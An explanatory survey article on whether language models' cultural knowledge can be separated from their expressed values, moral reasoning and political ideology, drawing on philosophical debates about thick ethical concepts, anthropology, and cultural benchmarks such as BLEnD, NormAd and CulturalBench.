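# Whether language models' cultural knowledge can be separated from moral reasoning, political ideology and values, and how each is evaluated

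## What cultural knowledge, values, moral reasoning and ideology are

People use the same few large language models in societies that differ in their customs, moral views and politics. Researchers therefore test whether a model gives correct information about a society, which moral and political positions its answers express, and how well it reasons about moral problems. They have not settled how far these tests measure different things. This matters in practice because a developer may want a model to explain Indian family life accurately to a French user without wanting it to adopt the majority view of divorce in either country.

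### Five constructs in one example

Questions about marriage in India illustrate the differences. One of the seed questions behind *Common to Whom?* (2026), a test of knowledge about customs in different Indian regions, asks which ornaments a bride traditionally wears at her wedding. A different question is what Indians think about divorce. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), a report by Evans, Lesage and colleagues for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 65% of Indian adults call divorce morally unacceptable, the highest share in 25 countries, compared with 23% in the United States and 6% in France. Someone could also ask the model whether divorce is wrong, without mentioning India or anywhere else. Or they could describe a particular couple and ask what the wife should do and why: the husband has gambled away the family's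 savings, the wife wants to leave, they have two children at school, and his elderly mother depends on the wife's care.

Each question probes a different construct, meaning something that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from answers or behaviour.

The question about ornaments tests cultural knowledge, which is correct information about what people in a society do, make, eat, celebrate or regard as polite. Local people supply the right answers. To build *BLEnD*, a test of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked five people from each place about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. Even on these familiar subjects, the five seldom all agreed. The most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

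Knowledge of values is correct information about what people in a society approve of or think important, whether or not the model expresses the same view. The correct answers usually come from surveys, often the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated in waves since 1981. Such facts go out of date. Evans and colleagues report that the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. A model that learned mostly from older text could misstate both. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) contrasts factual cultural knowledge with values themselves, which supply principles for judging, justifying and guiding behaviour. Under this distinction, knowledge of values is factual, since someone can know other people's principles without sharing them.

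When the question names no country, the answer gives the model's expressed stance, which is the position its output takes on a moral or political question when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone else. Prompts that test the two constructs can differ by only a few words. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reproduce a typical prompt, which asks whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits without entitlement is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. Without the people and the country, the same item tests stance. The stance is called "expressed" because an answer need not reflect a settled view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a research roadmap by Haas and colleagues, who point out that models can answer from several incompatible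 moral perspectives. One reply about divorce is therefore weak evidence of what the next reply will be.

The case of the gambling husband calls for moral reasoning, which means identifying the morally relevant considerations and weighing them to reach a judgment. The reasoning is distinct from the judgment itself. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides the skill into five parts. In the couple's case, these are picking out the relevant facts (the lost savings, the children and the dependent mother), deciding how much each counts, saying what kind of reason each gives (a promise, a harm, a duty of care), combining them in a verdict, and noticing what the description leaves out, such as whether the husband has sought treatment.

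Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formalise the difference between opinion and reasoning as two tasks. One is to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgments *j* that a population π would give on a moral question *q*. The other is to produce a judgment and a justification *r* that validly derives it from the principles of some moral theory *T*, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model could reproduce the 65% figure without offering any argument, or argue validly from Kantian premises to a verdict that most Indians reject. The distinction is useful, but their name for the first task, the "moral value problem", is also ambiguous. They introduce it as the question of whether a model's outputs reflect human moral values, which sounds like stance, but define it as predicting a population's answers, which is knowledge of values.

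Political ideology is a pattern of linked positions on many political issues, in which one position helps to predict the others, so measuring it takes more than one question. The idea goes back to the American political scientist Philip Converse, who called the link "constraint" in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). In his example, an observer can guess that a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension, is a conservative who also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Converse argued that logic explains little of this, and that people mostly learn from others which ideas go together. These combinations change over time. For example, the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town right by his day, but it had worked with the urban left some eighty years earlier.

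A stance on divorce, then, is not an ideology, and neither is an average of many stances. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with American legislators and finds that a model can score as moderate overall while giving strongly partisan answers on single issues. Mistral Large, a French model, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, which the usual American grouping of views would not have predicted.

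### Awareness, alignment and competence

The terms used in the research literature do not clearly separate these constructs. "Cultural awareness" is the loosest of the common terms. In *MCEval* (2025), it means recognising and understanding the differences and similarities among cultures, while *MAKIEval* (2025) applies it to how models encode and express cultural knowledge. *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both cultural goods, such as food, and values, such as how people behave under stress. A model could therefore get a high awareness score from its knowledge of food alone.

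"Cultural alignment" tends to refer to values. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) quotes and criticises a definition in which developers tailor AI systems to "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms" of a group of users. A researcher who tells a model to answer as an Indian and then compares the result with Indian survey data has mainly tested whether the model can describe Indian opinion, although "mirror" suggests that the model should hold those values itself. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English–Japanese translation, cites work by Kharchenko and coauthors in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but seldom adjusted their answers to suit. "Alignment" can refer either to having such knowledge or to using it.

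"Competence" has at least three meanings. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses it broadly, to mean accurate knowledge and the ability to notice when culture matters and to adapt content and tone. Anthropologists use the word in an older and narrower sense. Cultural consensus theory, which *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies to models, defines a culture as a distribution of shared meanings and expectations and gives each individual a cultural competence score within it.

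*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may pass a test of performance by imitating the surface of moral reasoning. Some researchers define "moral reasoning" broadly enough to include conduct. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of model abilities, includes in the term the commitment to stand by a judgment and the courage to act on it. Because this broader sense counts good reasoning and good conduct as one ability from the start, the narrower sense, which stops at the judgment, is better for studying separability. It leaves open whether the two go together.

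### Two ways of dividing up culture

Evaluations also depend on a view of what culture consists of. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) draws on anthropology to sort 127 natural language processing (NLP) publications into a taxonomy with three branches.

| Branch | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideational | concepts; knowledge; values; norms and morals; artifacts | a holiday such as Diwali; local farming knowledge; beauty standards; attitudes to filial obedience; poetry |
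| Linguistic | dialects; styles, registers and genres | African American English; slang and formality |
| Social | relationships; context; communicative goals; demographics | father and son; a wedding as a setting; an apology; income or education |

Liu and colleagues list knowledge and values as separate entries, which helps anyone who wants to test them separately. They define values as beliefs and desirable ends that people rank by importance, and say that these need not involve ethical judgment. They put rules for behaviour under norms and morals. The belief that divorce is wrong would therefore count as a moral norm, although survey researchers routinely treat it as a value. Political ideology, however, has no entry of its own. "Political view" appears only among demographics, as a characteristic of the speaker like nationality or family status. Liu and colleagues also say that NLP researchers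 often overlook the difference between descriptive morality (what a group holds to be right) and normative morality (what is right). This difference is close to the gap that Kierans and colleagues formalise.

Dev and colleagues divide culture differently. They put food and clothes under cultural production, weddings and funerals under behaviour and practices, and moral values under "knowledge and values", along with history and religious belief. Unlike the previous scheme, theirs puts knowledge and values in the same category.

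Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist whose questionnaires underlie much research on national cultures, compares culture to an onion in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*. The outer layers are symbols (words, dress, flags), then heroes, whom people take as models, then rituals such as greetings and ceremonies. He calls these three layers practices. At the core are values, which he describes as strong feelings with a plus and a minus pole, such as good and evil or decent and indecent. Outsiders can see practices, but their meaning lies in how insiders interpret them. A guest at an Indian wedding, for example, may see the bride's ornaments without knowing what they signify. Because values can't be seen, researchers infer them from conduct, including answers to questionnaires, though Hofstede warns against always taking those answers literally.

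He also had some evidence that the layers can vary independently. He found that national cultures differ mostly in values, but when he and his colleagues compared 20 units of organisations in Denmark and the Netherlands, they found only small differences in values and larger ones in practices. The sample was small and came from two countries with similar national scores, but the result does mean that an observer could not have inferred those workplaces' values from their practices.

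Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers' datasets instead represented culture through proxies, either demographic (a country, a language, a religion) or semantic (food, kinship terms, values). Region served as a proxy in 37 of 90 papers and language in 35. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, partly because instruments like the World Values Survey provided ready-made questions. Two papers can therefore both report on a model's understanding of "Indian culture" when one asks about recipes and the other about divorce, so different scores do not necessarily mean that their results conflict.

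### Three senses of "separable"

Some claims about separation concern how developers train and use a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and acquires extensive knowledge from them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or on human feedback about which answers people prefer. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, not its internal settings. A persona prompt, for instance, tells it to answer as a person of a given country, group or outlook.

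Whether knowledge can be separated from values may be a question about meaning, namely whether someone can state one without stating or implying the other. Analyzing concepts and examples can help answer this, and no experiment is necessary. A sentence about bridal ornaments seems to express no approval or disapproval. A sentence about which wedding gifts are rude is harder to classify, because reporting what people find rude is already reporting what they disapprove of. Kierans and colleagues' argument that predicting opinions and deriving judgments are independent tasks is also conceptual, so it would hold even if every existing model did both well or both badly.

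Two constructs are separable in measurement if a test can score one without the other affecting the result. The natural way to check is to give the same models a test of each and see whether the scores are correlated. Such comparisons can mislead in either direction. Scores may look unrelated because one test is unreliable and gives different results when reworded, or they may rise together because larger models do better at most things. A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its makers say it measures. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe a common example, in which researchers ask a question that names no country, find that the answer resembles Western opinion, and call the model culturally biased. That result reveals a bias in the default answer, but it does not prove that the model would fail if asked about India directly.

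In the remaining sense, two constructs are separable if a developer can change one in the model without changing the other. The best evidence for this is an intervention, with both constructs measured before and after. If fine-tuning turned a model from neutral to hostile on divorce, and it still gave 65% as the Indian figure, its stance would have changed while its knowledge stayed the same. Testing whether knowledge can change alone would need a separate experiment. Removing what a model has learned about Indian families might well damage its reasoning about an Indian divorce, which depends on those facts. Changing a stance with a persona prompt is weaker evidence than changing it by training, because it shows only that the model could already produce both stances.

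Converse's account of ideology contains the same two empirical questions. Constraint in his static sense is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the rest. Constraint in his dynamic sense is the probability that revising one idea forces a person to revise others. High static constraint does not guarantee high dynamic constraint. Two attitudes may occur together in a population only because both suit the interests of the same social class, and a person could then give up one and keep the other.

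## Whether facts about a culture can be stated apart from its values

Someone can report that 65% of Indian adults call divorce morally unacceptable without calling it unacceptable themselves. The conceptual case for separating cultural knowledge from values generalises this point. The case against begins with words like "rude", "modest" and "cruel", which people use to describe and judge conduct at the same time. Philosophers have argued about these words since the mid-twentieth century, and anthropologists have a related dispute about how much an observer must understand to describe a custom at all.

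### The argument for separation

The argument has four steps:

1. A sentence of the form "people in X believe that P is wrong" is about the people in X. Their attitudes make it true or false, and a survey can check it.
2. Whether P really is wrong makes no difference to the truth of the sentence, and neither does the speaker's opinion. A French supporter of divorce and an Indian opponent can both cite the 65% figure, and both are correct.
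3. Accepting such a sentence therefore commits nobody to a judgment about P, and accepting thousands of them doesn't either.
4. So a person or a language model could hold every true sentence of this form and endorse none of the beliefs they report.

These sentences are descriptive, while a verdict on divorce itself would be normative. The third step relies on a gap between the two that philosophers trace to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains Hume's Law as the claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs some evaluative content in its premises. To conclude from the survey that Indian couples ought not to divorce, someone would have to add a premise such as "people ought to follow the moral opinion of their society", which is itself a contentious moral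 principle.

The argument proves only that the separation is possible. A model could know all the facts and still let them influence its own judgments, and whether it does is a question for experiment. The argument also covers only facts stated as reports of belief, and much cultural knowledge isn't stated that way. A guidebook is more likely to state that a certain gift is rude than that 70% of residents believe it is rude. The two sides disagree about whether the guidebook's sentence has value-neutral content.

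### Words that describe and judge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called ethical concepts such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude "thick". He described their use as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether someone is a coward, so people can apply the word correctly or incorrectly, and when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act. Thin concepts, such as good, bad and ought, have little or no descriptive content. Many kinds of act can be bad, but a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others.

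Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, used the word "rude" to attack Hume's Law. She argued that if an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude. Calling it rude condemns it, so a condemnation seems to follow from a plain fact. Her critics replied with words that many people reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd and therefore bad in some way, but a person can obviously notice the display without condemning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat this reply as decisive, because refusing to call something lewd doesn't show that it isn't, just as refusing to say "prune" doesn't show that a dried plum isn't a prune.

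In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) discussed the word "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel criticises him both as a teacher and as a man, but a historian can use the same word simply to describe a monarch. Putnam's opponents hoped to split the word into a neutral description and an attitude, and he replied that nobody can say what the description is. It can't be "causing deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel, while someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

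John McDowell turned this difficulty into a general argument. He thought an outsider could not apply "modest" correctly to new cases without some idea of why the community cares about modesty. If a neutral description covered exactly the cases that the community calls modest, an outsider could do this just by learning the description. For example, an outsider who had memorised which parts of the body to cover would not know how to judge a tight garment that covers all of them, or a boastful remark by someone in a long coat.

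The defenders of thick concepts disagree, however, about what the outsider lacks. Williams held that an insightful observer can understand and predict the use of a concept without sharing the values behind it, if they can imaginatively grasp its evaluative point. Putnam thought that a person who had never shared the relevant ethical point of view could not acquire the concept. On Williams's view, the observer needs more knowledge of values but no new convictions, so the four-step argument still holds. But if Putnam is right, a system that had never held any ethical outlook could not fully understand what it reported.

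Williams has the better case, at least about particular communities. An atheist who studies religion can often tell what believers will call blasphemous. To explain how such a person can speak, Williams gives the example of a school whose pupils call one of its buildings "Weeds", a name that only members of the school may properly use. An outsider can't say in his own voice that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true. With a thick concept, the outsider has no independent word for what the concept describes, but he can still speak of "what they call" modest. He shows that he understands them by using that phrase intelligently.

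### Attempts to isolate the description

R. M. Hare, Foot's main opponent, held that people can agree that an act was rude without thinking any worse of it. His example was a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher told the boy that hitting him was rude, and the boy later admitted this to the classmate with a grin. Putnam convincingly replied that the boy may have thought that rudeness is a fault but that his victim deserved it. If rudeness were not a fault, "it is sometimes right to be rude" would be no more worth saying than "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant."

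Later separabilists, who think a word's description and evaluation can be separated, no longer claimed that the description alone settles which cases the word applies to. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed that calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution that has them good. The evaluation ("good") and the description ("a distribution") are distinct, but an outsider who knows both still can't predict how a community will use the word until he learns which properties its members think make a distribution good. Elstein and Hurka can therefore accept McDowell's observation about outsiders without accepting his conclusion. On their account, the outsider is missing a fact about what people value, which he could in principle learn.

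The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen went further and placed the evaluation outside the word's meaning, in the assumptions speakers usually make when they use it. In support, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people accept sentences in which a speaker calls a woman chaste while leaving open whether chastity is good. But people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" tend to avoid the word even in a denial ("Isolde isn't chaste") or a question ("Is Isolde chaste?"), because the approval still comes across. A writer who wants to describe a culture neutrally therefore has to disclaim that approval explicitly or attribute the word to somebody else.

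The failure to find a neutral equivalent for "cruel" may also prove less than Putnam thought. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why no neutral definition seems to capture such words. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the fact/value distinction but still considers the argument from thick concepts too good to be true. Much of the dispute rests on philosophers' own sense of which sentences sound odd. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, describe theirs as the first empirical study of whether the descriptive and evaluative components of these words separate in ordinary usage.

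### Thick description and the choice of facts

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, raised a different difficulty, which concerns practices more than words. He took the phrase "thick description" and an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record no difference. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink. What each boy is doing depends on his intention and on a code the others share. For Geertz, culture consists of such "webs of significance", so an observer who leaves out the meaning of a practice has not yet identified it.

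His field notes contain a messier example. In 1912, in the highlands of central Morocco, robbers from a rebel Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed his two guests. Under the traditional rules of trade pacts, Cohen could claim four or five times the value of the stolen goods. He and an allied sheikh seized the tribe's sheep, and after long talks the two sides agreed on 500 sheep as damages. The French, who had prohibited the pacts, did not believe his story. They accused him of spying for the rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. A reader who knew only who rode where and which animals changed hands could not tell whether this was a theft, a settlement or a spy's cover story.

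Describing the sheep as damages requires a rule about what Cohen was owed. But a historian can state the rule without thinking it fair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that thick descriptions in Geertz's sense need not evaluate anything. Geertz's argument counts against describing practices while ignoring what participants think and value, but it does not show that the describer must agree with them. Having to interpret participants' views does make error more likely, since anthropologists' data are, in Geertz's phrase, "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

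A further objection is that someone has to choose which facts represent a culture. An account of Indian weddings could describe the ornaments and food but leave out dowry, flattering its subject without saying anything false. Putnam argued that even physicists rely on values, such as simplicity and coherence, when they choose between theories. He distinguished these from ethical values, so a choice can involve values without being a moral one. Choosing whether to mention dowry probably is a moral choice, but it reflects the values of whoever compiled the account, which need not be those of the people described or of a reader who learns from it.

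### A food taboo and a disputed holiday

The Muslim prohibition of pork fits the separabilists' view fairly well. "Many Muslims do not eat pork" describes conduct but not a taboo, because people also avoid foods that they dislike or can't afford. As with the wink, the observer has to add what the conduct means, that these Muslims regard eating pork as forbidden. That is a fact about their values, and a non-Muslim can state it without accepting the prohibition. An outsider can also describe what is forbidden in nearly neutral terms, as "anything that comes from a pig", and could apply that description to a sweet made with pork gelatine.

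The neutral description does not settle borderline cases, such as whether a starving traveller may eat pork (Islamic law generally allows it) or whether a host who serves pork alongside other dishes has been disrespectful to a Muslim guest. To answer those questions, the outsider has to know what the rule is for and how it ranks against other concerns, as McDowell and Williams would expect.

Facts about Australia Day are harder to separate from values. The holiday falls on 26 January, the anniversary of the day in 1788 when a British fleet arrived at Sydney Cove to found a colony. People can state the date and the event without taking sides, but many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people call the holiday Invasion Day. A separabilist could isolate a descriptive part of "invasion", roughly the arrival of outsiders who take control of land by force, and a speaker could then call the landing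 an invasion without judging whether it was bad. Most listeners would still guess the speaker's politics from the word, just as they would if the speaker called the same event the birth of the nation.

Attributing views to the people who hold them solves the problem of wording. For example, some Australians celebrate 26 January, while others mourn and call it Invasion Day. Each of these facts can be stated without judging the holiday, but neither represents all Australians. If a test asks what Australians do on that day and allows only one correct answer, its designer must choose between a barbecue and a protest march, and rewording the answer cannot make that choice neutral.

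### Two critiques of cultural benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to score models, have brought versions of these arguments into research on language models. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) begins by reviewing 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024 for limitations that the researchers acknowledged. In 40% of the papers, the researchers said they had covered only a few cultures, and in 28% they said their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. In 12% they acknowledged treating culture as static, and in 14% they worried about collecting stereotypes as if these were knowledge.

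Zhou and colleagues' main argument concerns datasets that some researchers build by searching online discussions for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". The argument for separation uses sentences of the same form. Zhou and colleagues analyse such statements using indexicality, the process by which people link a sign to a social meaning. Calling a fizzy drink "pop" is evidence that the speaker comes from the American Midwest, whereas remarking that Midwesterners say "pop" is evidence of a belief about Midwesterners. That belief is itself a piece of culture and may belong to a different group. Datasets built from remarks therefore record how the writers picture a culture, perhaps in a post about culture shock, and leave out anything people don't think worth mentioning. They can also preserve an image after the facts have changed. For example, people still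 describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

This objection is about evidence, not about whether facts can be separated from values in principle. "People in X believe that P is wrong" is still a factual claim, but a sentence collected from the internet may be poor evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues write in one place that these methods "can only learn stereotypes", and in another that the methods primarily capture stereotypes and incidentally capture the cultures. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since they accept that beliefs about a group often grow out of real habits. They did not measure how many of the collected statements are false.

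AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, drew on anthropology, including Geertz, to examine how 20 benchmarks frame culture. Their framework has four parts:

- **Knowledge:** culture consists of facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, such as foods and holidays.
- **Preference:** culture consists of shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or from the combined judgments of annotators, the people who label the data.
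- **Dynamics** (the abstract has "performance"): culture is something that people enact in particular situations, through conversation, stories and the expression of emotion.
- **Bias:** culture appears in the stereotypes that a model repeats about groups.

They found that most prominent benchmarks use the knowledge or preference framing. The framework separates knowledge of customs from attitudes, but its preference category is ambiguous in the same way as "cultural alignment", because it covers both predicting a society's attitudes and expressing them.

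AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the benchmarks for six faults. Their table has 21 rows, one more than the stated total. They marked down 20 for drawing on sources that over-represent Western, urban and online populations, and 16 for letting a few annotators stand for a whole group. Six equate countries with cultures, and four strip away context. Seven reduce moral judgment to survey-style scales or yes/no choices, and six of those seven also treat a culture as if its members agreed on the answer. This last fault is concentrated in the tests of morals and norms, where disagreement matters most. The counts are only a rough guide, because one entry, COCO-LM, is a method for pretraining language models, not a cultural benchmark.

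The researchers mainly recommend that social scientists help lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the results. They want designers to treat nationality as one layer of identity among several, and to compare how people use a concept such as freedom or kinship in legal, religious, activist and everyday settings. They also want annotators to be able to express ambiguity and dissent, and community members to help decide what counts as success. They advise designers to combine all four framings and to observe how models behave in open-ended interactions. Their proposal to map controversies is the most relevant to Australia Day. A benchmark would record several accepted answers and the dispute between them, whereas designers now usually keep the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise.

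### The defence of simpler tests

Richer tests are expensive, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that simple formats such as surveys and fixed labels let researchers compare many populations and models. An open-ended scenario written with one community may portray that community better, but it is difficult to score and to repeat elsewhere. Neither group of critics ran an experiment to show that richer tests better predict a model's behaviour, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that they did not assess how benchmarks affect real applications.

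Zhou and colleagues defend narrower tests on practical grounds. They suggest that much current work would make more sense as localisation, which means adapting a product for particular users. Software companies localised their programs long before machine translation worked well, because they had to translate only the text in the program, and only into the languages they chose to support. Similarly, a developer doesn't have to define culture to test whether a shopping agent avoids foods that break a customer's religious dietary laws. Choosing which users to serve is still a value judgment, but the developer has to make it openly. The relevant groups may not be national. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a healthcare chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

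## Tests of concrete cultural knowledge and why they are hard to extend

To test what a model knows about a culture, evaluators need something to check its answers against. Some ask the model fixed questions and compare its answers with those of local people. Others let it write freely and then look up what it mentions in a reference work. These methods work well for snacks, clothes and festivals but are much harder to apply to values.

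### Counting the things a model mentions

*MAKIEval*, by Zhao and colleagues, is an automatic version of the free-writing method. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers give a model an open prompt about a topic such as food, clothing or books, and collect 500 responses. They do this in 13 languages.
2. Software picks out the cultural entities in each text, meaning named things such as a dish, a garment or a novel.
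3. The software matches each entity to an entry in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. An entry has the same identifier in every language, so a samosa counts as the same thing in an English text and a Hindi one. The entry may also record facts such as a dish's country of origin.
4. The researchers compute four scores from the matched entities.

Granularity is how precisely the entities are named ("masala dosa" is more precise than "pancake"). Diversity is how many different entities appear. Specificity is how closely they are tied to the culture in question, judged partly by their origin as recorded in Wikidata. Consensus is how much the entities a model mentions overlap when the prompt is in different languages. It is measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

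Suppose a model is asked about Indian food. It mentions biryani, dosa, samosa and naan in English, and biryani, samosa, khichdi and poha in Hindi. Two of the six different dishes appear in both lists, so the consensus is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models with 1,716 prompts covering 19 countries and regions and six topics. Consensus was only about 0.11 to 0.21, which for two lists of equal length means that roughly a fifth to a third of the items in one also appear in the other. Diversity could also be very low, with 499 of the 500 texts in one set naming the same book. Low consensus is harder to interpret than low diversity, because a model that can name a hundred Indian dishes might give different examples in each language.

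The researchers acknowledge that their method covers concrete cultural expression and does not extend to moral reasoning, political ideology or values.

### Knowledge that does not surface

A model may know more than it mentions, even about concrete things. Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to show more cultural awareness in English, which might suggest that they know little about a culture in its own language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives a different explanation, based on about 80 models and 13 locales. It uses questions about local culture and questions unrelated to culture, each asked in English and in the local language. The unrelated questions measure how well a model handles the language itself.

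In an invented example, a model gets 80% of general questions right in English and 60% in Amharic, but 55% and 50% of questions about Ethiopia. English's lead falls from 20 points to 5 when the subject is Ethiopia, so Amharic seems to give better access to the local facts. The real analysis compares abilities rather than percentages, and estimates them with a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is ability and b is the difficulty of the question. After correcting for the general gap between languages, local languages had an advantage in nearly all combinations of model and locale.

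Scores also depend on whether the prompt names the culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers with and without explicit cultural context and reports gaps of more than 10% in most of the models tested. A low score when the prompt doesn't name the culture is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Questions with an answer key

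Fixed questions avoid part of this problem by naming the country. A typical item from BLEnD asks for a common snack for preschool children in a given country. Myung and colleagues wrote 500 such templates and used them in two formats. In the short-answer format, a reply counts as correct if any local annotator gave it, even if only one in five did. In the multiple-choice format, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options come from other countries. The researchers dropped multiple-choice questions on which every answer had only one vote, because these had no typical answer.

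The 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 scored best, but reviewers classed 48% of its wrong answers about Ethiopia as stereotypical. Asked about food in West Java, it often answered "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, whatever the question.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 pairs of languages and cultures and opened it to outside teams. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that the organisers used as a baseline, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, level with the best team. Its scores ranged from 31% for Morocco in Arabic to 85% for Singapore in English.

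The organisers say that the questions had no objectively correct answers, and even everyday facts needed detailed rules. They counted "fruit" and "mango" as different answers. After allowing for spelling and grammar, they required an exact match because a similar answer can still be wrong, such as "bread" for a breakfast croissant. They also told question writers to avoid stereotypical questions, such as who usually does the household chores. This was sensible, but it excluded a question closely related to values, since the answer may depend on what a society expects of women and men.

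CulturalBench has 1,227 questions about 45 regions, and five people checked each question. One question asks which utensils Chinese people usually use. It has more than one right answer, but models tended to choose only one. The easy version of the test is multiple choice. The hard version presents each option separately, and a model must correctly judge all of them true or false to get credit. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, scored 61.5% on the hard version, 27.3 points below its score on the easy one. People scored 92.6% on the hard version. Both versions test the same facts, so readers can learn little about how much a model knows from a single score unless they also know the format.

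### Left hands and leftovers

With etiquette, the answer key begins to include values. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, used GPT-4 to turn entries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, into 2,633 short stories about manners in 75 countries. In one example, Sarah eats with her left hand, and the model must judge whether this is socially acceptable by answering yes, no or neutral. The story itself never mentions a country. The prompt supplies context at one of three levels:

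| Context | What the prompt adds | Accuracy of the best models | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | "avoid eating with your left hand" | 82–88% | 95.6% |
| Value and country | "hygiene in dining"; India | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Country only | India | 51–56% | not tested separately |

A model given the rule can apply it to the story without knowing anything about India, but a model given only the country has to recall the rule from memory. At the intermediate level, the prompt hints at the reason for the rule, and the model has to work out which custom follows from it. The human figure at that level comes from a small study in which graduate students from India, China and South Korea judged stories about their own countries, with 12 stories per country. The models were tested on 75 countries, so the gap probably overstates how far they were behind an ordinary person.

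The country-only question tests knowledge of values, at least in the modest form of table manners. As with the pork taboo, the correct answer depends on what people disapprove of and not only on what they usually do. The same is true of an Egyptian item in which a guest eats everything on his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. The answer key marks this as unacceptable because leaving a little food signals abundance and appreciation. Without any context, either story would test the model's own stance instead.

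These constructs are easily mixed up, as the label "neutral" illustrates, which means that a story neither follows nor breaks the chosen rule. In a Mexican example, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, while the rule is about complimenting the food. The correct answer is "neutral", but a model that called Alex's generosity acceptable would hardly be making a cultural mistake. Leading models averaged only 42% on neutral stories, even when given the rule. Rao and colleagues suspect overconfidence and a tendency to agree. Some of the errors may also come from this unusual meaning of "neutral", although human judges evidently understood it, since they scored 98% on these items.

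Rao and colleagues also say that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant account of each country. This limitation may be tolerable in a test about table manners but would be serious in one about divorce.

### What happens when the subject is a value

If Zhao and colleagues' software processed texts about divorce in India, it could match the word "divorce" to a Wikidata entry, since the database covers abstract topics as well as dishes. But the entry identifies only the topic, so a text that condemns divorce and one that defends it would both match it, and the consensus score would treat them as agreeing. To tell them apart, someone would have to create identifiers for positions, such as "divorce is always wrong" and "divorce is wrong while the children are young", and decide how finely to divide them. There is no standard list of such positions, as there is for the names of dishes.

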